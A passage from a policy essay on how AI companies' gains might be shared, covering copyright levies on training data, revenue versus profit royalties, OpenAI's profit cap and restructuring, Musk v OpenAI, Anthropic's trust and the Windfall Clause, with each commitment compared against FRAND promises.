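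International law could be a further obstacle. The Berne Convention, the main copyright treaty, allows exceptions to authors' rights only in certain special cases, and only if the exceptions do not conflict with the normal use of the work or unreasonably harm the author's interests. Wolters Kluwer's *Collective Licensing for Gen AI Training* warns that a licence covering virtually any work that can go into a training dataset may be too broad to count as a special case. TRIPS contains a similar test for copyright, but it does not limit the reasons for which a government can license a patent. A government may therefore have less freedom to license a novel for AI training than to license a patented medicine.

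### Compensation for proven losses

The economist Joshua Gans has proposed letting developers train models without permission. Instead of paying everyone whose work they used, they would have to compensate only copyright owners who could prove that the model had caused them a loss.

This would keep payments close to actual harm. A news agency whose subscribers had cancelled and switched to a chatbot might have a strong claim. An author whose sales had not changed would receive nothing, and developers would not have to pay for millions of works that made no difference to anyone's income.

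Individuals would struggle to prove their claims, though. Suppose a travel writer's income falls from $50,000 a year to $40,000 after chatbots become popular. The writer would have to show how much of the $10,000 loss was due to AI rather than to social media or a weak year for tourism, and then which of several developers caused it. Expert evidence could easily cost more than the claim is worth. Collective claims would help, but they would bring back some of the averaging that Gans's approach is meant to avoid.

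The choice also depends on the purpose of the payment. Compensation for losses pays people who already earned money from their work, but gives nothing to the many people who wrote forum posts or encyclopedia entries for free, even if their writing made the model better. A levy can pay the projects that hosted such writing, as Open Future intends, but only if the law gives them a share.

### Revenue or profit?

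The amount a rate applies to can matter more than the rate itself, though the rate gets most of the attention in these debates. Fortune reported that Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The table shows what Anthropic would have owed for that quarter under different rules. The EU figure assumes, for illustration, that a fifth of its revenue came from selling model access in the EU.

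| Payment base | Rate | Payment for the quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Worldwide revenue | 1% | $170 million |
| Worldwide revenue | 1.5% | $255 million |
| Worldwide revenue | 5% | $850 million |
| Worldwide revenue | 7% | $1.19 billion |
| EU revenue from model access | 1% | $34 million |
| Operating profit | Any | Nothing |

The 5 and 7 per cent rates come from the German MEP Axel Voss, who suggested a temporary fee in that range on global revenue. Open Future's *Licensing, Levies, and the Limits of Copyright* criticised him for not saying whose revenue he meant or which activities it should come from.

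A company that is losing money would owe nothing under a royalty on profit. If Anthropic had instead paid 1 per cent of its revenue and could not pass the cost on to customers, its operating loss would have grown by 30 per cent, to $737 million. But a fast-growing developer can go for years without a profit because it spends everything it earns on the next model, and authors would receive nothing in the meantime. Profit also depends on how it is defined. Anthropic's net loss for the same quarter was $23.3 billion, mostly because of an accounting charge on convertible notes that had little to do with the cost of running its models.

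Revenue is harder to manipulate, but it is not always easy to identify. Google has built its Gemini models into search, Gmail and Maps, which earn money largely from advertising, so somebody has to decide how much of that income is due to AI. Open Future's proposal would treat some uses as a sale of model access even when no customer pays for the model separately, but it leaves open how to measure them.

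Whether the royalty applies to worldwide or domestic revenue matters when several countries adopt the same system. If 20 countries each charged 1 per cent of worldwide revenue, as India's choice of base would allow, Anthropic would owe 20 per cent, or $3.4 billion for the quarter. This is a royalty stack with governments in place of patent owners. If each country instead charged 1 per cent of the revenue earned within its borders, the total could not exceed $170 million, however many countries took part.

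A revenue royalty can also exempt small developers at little cost. If the first $1 billion of revenue each quarter were exempt, Anthropic would pay 1 per cent of the remaining $16 billion, or $160 million instead of $170 million, and a start-up with $50 million in revenue would pay nothing.

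## Would the AI companies' own promises to share gains hold?

Governments would have less need for levies and licences if AI developers shared their gains voluntarily, as OpenAI and the founders of Anthropic have promised to do. However, the people meant to benefit could enforce almost none of these promises. OpenAI's most specific commitment, a limit on investors' returns, lasted only from 2019 to 2025. The Windfall Clause, a proposed contract committing companies to donate part of any enormous profit, would be more binding, but no leading developer appears to have signed one.

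### OpenAI's profit cap

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to use any influence over artificial general intelligence (AGI) "for the benefit of all". It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The charter also says that OpenAI's "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", but it doesn't specify how much OpenAI would share, with whom or when.

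Fortune (2026) found that OpenAI's filings for 2016 and 2017 included the aim of spreading AI's benefits "as widely and evenly" as possible. OpenAI's current mission is only to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, which the company could arguably achieve by making everyone slightly better off and its shareholders immensely rich.

OpenAI's profit cap was a more concrete promise. In 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit company to raise capital and announced that first-round investors could earn at most 100 times their investment, with anything above the caps going to its nonprofit parent. OpenAI negotiated each investor's cap separately and expected later caps to be lower, according to *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*.

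The limits were still very high. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who heard Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, gives figures in her *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). The for-profit company's overall cap was "north of $250 billion", and the nonprofit would share in the remaining returns only after that. Microsoft's caps were as follows:

| Year | Microsoft's investment | Cap on its return |
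|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $1 billion | $20 billion |
| 2021 | $2 billion | $12 billion |
| 2023 | $10 billion | $60 billion, rising by 20% a year from January 2025 |

After ten annual increases, the last of these caps would have reached about $372 billion, so Microsoft could have received several times more before the nonprofit got anything from that investment.

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The profit caps ended, and the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received shares instead. It held about 26 per cent and Microsoft 27 per cent, according to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of the restructuring, valued the foundation's stake at close to $200 billion in September.

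Whether the foundation gained or lost depends on how much OpenAI eventually earns. Suppose that the overall cap had stayed at $250 billion and that the foundation's 26 per cent never changed:

| Total returns over OpenAI's lifetime | Nonprofit's share under the cap | Nonprofit's share at 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | Nothing | $52 billion |
| $1 trillion | $750 billion | $260 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9.75 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

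The two arrangements pay the foundation the same at about $338 billion. The real difference between them is smaller because later investments and the annual increases raised the caps, and the foundation also holds a warrant for more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Still, the new arrangement pays the foundation more if OpenAI is moderately successful and much less if it builds transformative AI, which was the case the cap was meant for.

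OpenAI could drop its cap on investors' returns because the cap was a term in private agreements between the company, its investors and the nonprofit. Members of the public had no contract to rely on.

### The undertakings to Delaware and California

The restructuring did need the cooperation of two state attorneys general, who supervise charities. Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings agreed not to object after OpenAI accepted conditions. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that she represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity".

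OpenAI also signed the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). The foundation appoints and can remove the company's directors as long as it keeps a special class of shares. The company must publish a yearly report on its progress towards the mission. The foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or of mission. A San Francisco court hears any dispute, and the agreement ends only if both sides consent.

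These terms are much easier to enforce than the charter, but they contain very little about sharing money. The foundation does not have to pay out any particular sum. Directors must put the mission ahead of shareholders' interests only in decisions about safety and security, so they may still consider profit when setting prices or choosing which countries to serve.

One clause requires the company to give the foundation, free of charge, the AI models and other services it reasonably needs for its mission. If they disagree about what is reasonable, the foundation's board decides. The foundation could perhaps use this clause to offer free AI services to clinics in poor countries, although it has no duty to do so.

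However, the foundation's independence is doubtful. In September 2026 only one of its directors, Zico Kolter, did not also sit on the company's board. The agreement required a second such director by late October, and Not For Private Gain complained that OpenAI had yet to name one. The foundation's board can also decide to give up its special shares. An attorney general could sue over a breach, but is an elected state official with many other priorities, and most of the intended beneficiaries cannot vote in California or Delaware.

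### Who can sue: Musk v OpenAI

Musk co-founded OpenAI and gave it about $38 million. In August 2024 he sued, claiming that his donations had created a charitable trust and that OpenAI had breached it by becoming a closed, profit-making business. The law professor Geeta Kohli Tewari told Fortune (2025) that a donor without a binding contract cannot control whether a nonprofit becomes a for-profit company.

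Judge Gonzalez Rogers disagreed about Musk's right to bring the case, holding in a January 2026 order that a donor who creates a charitable trust can sue to enforce it. She relied partly on a 2005 case in which a court let a donor sue after UCLA failed to appoint anyone qualified to the professorship in heart and chest surgery that the donor had funded. Musk still had to prove that he had given the money for a specific purpose, because a gift for a charity's general purposes does not create a trust.

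The trial never settled that point. On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, a jury took two hours to find that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for suing (Fortune, 2026). OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the jury was only advisory but that the judge accepted its verdict. Musk announced an appeal (The Decoder, 2026).

The jury's verdict left open whether donors to nonprofit AI laboratories can challenge a conversion, as The Next Web concluded, but the judge had already ruled that Musk could sue. Her ruling does not bind other courts, and the appeal could change it.

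Even if a company's promise to benefit "all of humanity" is legally binding, very few people can enforce it. California limits lawsuits over charitable trusts to the attorney general, trustees, donors and others with a "special interest", partly to protect charities from harassment by the general public. Being part of "all of humanity" does not give a teacher in Kenya a special interest. A promise to everyone is therefore harder to enforce than a FRAND promise, which benefits a limited group of manufacturers.

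The deadline for suing is another problem. OpenAI changed gradually, and Musk argued that he had not understood the full extent of the change until 2023. The jury's verdict means he should have sued sooner. Someone who waits until an AI company has large profits to share may likewise find that the deadline passed years earlier. A contract with yearly payments would reduce this risk, because each missed payment would normally start a new deadline.

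### Anthropic's trust and its founders' pledges

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (October 2026), its Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board, and the trustees may not directly hold company stock. On almost all other matters, a single share that the seven co-founders hold through a company carries 50.1 per cent of the vote.

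Anthropic's trust could elect directors who favour cheap access for poorer countries, but nothing in these arrangements requires the directors to share a given amount of the gains. The trust's power has no end date, but Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent.

The founders have each pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity, which they can do without losing voting control. This could be a very large sum, but it would come from the founders' own wealth and would not affect the company's future profits. If the founders together owned 10 per cent of the company, they would be giving away 8 per cent of its value. They could choose to spend it on medical research in California or on cash for families in Malawi. American courts sometimes enforce a pledge to a particular charity that has relied on it, but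 nobody has an obvious claim to enforce a general intention to give.

Delaware law also lets shareholders of a public benefit corporation sue if its directors fail to balance profit against the public purpose. If the company is listed, holding $2 million of its stock is enough to sue. But members of the public cannot sue merely because they would benefit from the purpose.

### How the Windfall Clause works

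A company that signed a Windfall Clause would promise, before it had any serious prospect of enormous profits, to donate part of them if they came. O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in *The Windfall Clause*, propose rates that work like income tax brackets, with a higher rate on each further slice of profit. The brackets are shares of world output, so they grow with the world economy. World output is now roughly $120 trillion a year, which gives these thresholds:

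| Annual profit as a share of world output | Equivalent today | Rate on that slice |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Up to $120 billion | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | $120 billion to $1.2 trillion | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | $1.2 trillion to $12 trillion | 20% |
| Over 10% | Over $12 trillion | 50% |

A company with a profit of $200 billion would owe:

> ($200 billion − $120 billion) × 1% = $800 million

A company with a profit of $2 trillion would owe:

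> ($1.08 trillion × 1%) + ($800 billion × 20%) = $170.8 billion

The first payment is 0.4 per cent of profit and the second is 8.5 per cent. The second would equal about four-fifths of the official aid rich countries gave in 2024.

Because the brackets apply to each company separately, the total owed depends on how many companies earn the profits. One company that earned $12 trillion would owe about $2.17 trillion, while ten companies that earned $1.2 trillion each would owe $108 billion in total. The low payment from ten companies makes sense if the aim is to restrain a dominant winner, but not if it is to share the gains from AI with the rest of the world. Separate brackets would also reward a company for splitting itself up, unless the contract counted all the parts together.

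Directors must act in their company's interests, so shareholders might object to such a pledge. O'Keefe and colleagues answer that American courts generally defer to directors on donations and judge a decision by what was known at the time. They compare the pledge to stock options, which may cost a company little when it grants them and become worth billions later. In their example, a company has a 1 per cent chance of earning $5 trillion a year by 2060, in which case it would owe $488 billion a year. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, the expected cost in 2019 was about $649 million, 60 per cent more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015.

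This defence weakens as huge profits become more likely. At a 10 per cent chance, the same pledge would cost about $6.5 billion, and more if the profits were also closer. Companies would therefore be wise to sign early, because directors who wait may find the pledge harder to justify.

Another objection is that governments should tax the profits instead, since voters can hold them accountable for how they spend the money. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that tax might be better overall, but argue that a clause needs the agreement of only a few companies and can send money abroad, which most taxes do not. They say careful drafting could close accounting loopholes, but concede that the clause alone probably could not stop a company that deliberately ignored it.

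### Why a company might sign

Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, argue that signing could be in a company's own interest. In their model, companies race to build transformative AI. Precautions slow them down, so each is tempted to cut corners, and a disaster leaves everyone with nothing. When the companies know each other's abilities, the leader chooses its level of safety as follows:

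> Chance of avoiding disaster = leader's advantage ÷ how much companies mind losing

On the model's scale, a score of 0.5 means a company considers a rival's victory half as bad as a disaster. The chance of avoiding disaster is the leader's advantage divided by this score, up to a maximum of 100 per cent. If the advantage is 0.2, the chance is 0.2 ÷ 0.5, or 40 per cent. With a prize worth 100, the leader's expected gain is 40.

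Suppose that every company pledges half the prize to good causes and values each donated dollar at 60 cents. Losing matters less, because the loser also values the winner's donations. In the model, this reduces how much companies mind losing from 0.5 to 0.3125, and the chance of avoiding disaster rises to 64 per cent. The leader keeps 50 and values the donated 50 at 30, so it can expect 64 per cent of 80, or about 51, which is more than it could expect without the pledges.

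Bova and colleagues found that companies have more reason to join when the race is more dangerous, for example because there are more competitors. With two companies in a moderately dangerous race, each would be willing to pledge the whole prize if it valued a donated dollar at about 60 cents or more. Even after learning who was ahead, companies usually preferred having a clause to having none.

These results depend on strong assumptions: the clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, there is a single winner, nobody can earn a windfall without risking disaster, and a disaster destroys the whole prize. A company so far ahead that it can already take full safety precautions gains nothing from signing, but it would probably have the most to share.

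The model also assumes that the winner pays. But once the winner has built the technology safely, it has already benefited from a calmer race and would be richer if it broke its promise. Bova and colleagues show that companies would often want a clause to remain in force during the race, but not that the winner would honour it afterwards.

The rates O'Keefe and colleagues propose may also be too low to discourage companies from racing. A company with a profit of $2 trillion would give away only 8.5 per cent of it. In the example above, sharing that much raises the chance of avoiding disaster from 40 to about 42 per cent. A clause that changed companies' behaviour would have to take much more, and companies would presumably be slower to sign it.

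### How the promises compare with FRAND

The table sets these commitments against the features that make FRAND promises enforceable.

| Commitment | Written form | Who can enforce it | What the promisor gains | Court | Cost of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRAND promise | Irrevocable undertaking | Any maker of products to the standard | A place in the standard | National courts | Loss of an injunction; sometimes damages |
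| OpenAI's charter | Public statement | Nobody directly | Goodwill | None named | Bad publicity |
| OpenAI's profit cap, until 2025 | Private agreements | The nonprofit | A way to raise capital while keeping its mission | Ordinary courts | Excess returns owed to the nonprofit |
| OpenAI's undertakings to California | Signed agreement | The attorney general | No objection to the restructuring | San Francisco Superior Court | A court order, but no fixed penalty |
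| Anthropic's trust | Corporate documents, open to amendment | Mainly the trustees | Goodwill | Ordinary courts | Directors may lose their seats |
| Anthropic founders' pledges | Personal pledges | Nobody obvious | Goodwill | None named | Bad publicity |
| Windfall Clause, if signed | Contract | Whoever the contract names | Goodwill, perhaps a safer race | Whichever the contract names | Whatever the contract provides |

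OpenAI's commitments to California come closest to a FRAND promise, largely because OpenAI needed something in return. But they mostly protect the foundation's control of the company and let the foundation decide how much to share.

### Making the promises firmer

A contract could name the organisations a company must pay, such as the Global Fund or the health ministries of the poorest countries. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh note that the human-rights argument for sharing is strongest where basic needs go unmet, which would support starting with the poorest people. The Windfall Trust, a later initiative, has explored a standing fund that would share AI wealth with people worldwide. Such a fund could sue for a missed payment. But a list written today may not suit the world of 2050, and governments would fight over who ran the fund. A recipient that depended on the company might also be reluctant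 to sue it, as the overlap between the OpenAI Foundation's board and OpenAI's suggests.

The contract could base payment on revenue, as a royalty does, so that a company would pay even while making losses. A transfer of equity avoids later arguments about accounting, because the recipient owns its share from the start. But new share issues can shrink that stake. If OpenAI issued new shares equal to a quarter of the existing ones, a holding of 26 per cent would fall to 20.8 per cent. An owner with most of its wealth in one AI company may also hesitate to demand lower prices from it.

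The duty should also survive a reorganisation. In 2019 OpenAI moved substantially all of its intellectual property, and all its employees, from the nonprofit to the for-profit company. Under ETSI's rules, a FRAND promise binds a patent's next owner, and an AI contract could similarly bind whoever acquires the model weights or the business. The duty would be harder to apply to a company founded by former employees, who take their skills but not the weights. Extending the contract to such companies could discourage people from starting competitors.

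The parties could agree in advance on an arbitration tribunal. More than 170 countries have joined the New York Convention, which requires their courts to enforce most foreign arbitration awards, so a recipient could pursue the company's assets in many countries. The tribunal would need a precise formula, since arbitrators could not easily put a figure on "broadly distributed benefits". Arbitration is also usually private, so the public would find it hard to check whether the company had paid. A company rich enough to owe trillions might also have enough influence over governments to obstruct enforcement.

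Finally, governments could make a pledge a condition of public contracts or access to their markets. Companies would then get something in return, as vaccine makers get virus samples under the influenza framework, but the inducement would have to be large. A company that saw a 10 per cent chance of owing $170.8 billion next year would put the expected cost at about $17 billion, and would refuse to sign for a contract worth $2 billion. Access to the whole EU market might be enough, if the EU were willing to bargain on behalf of people elsewhere.
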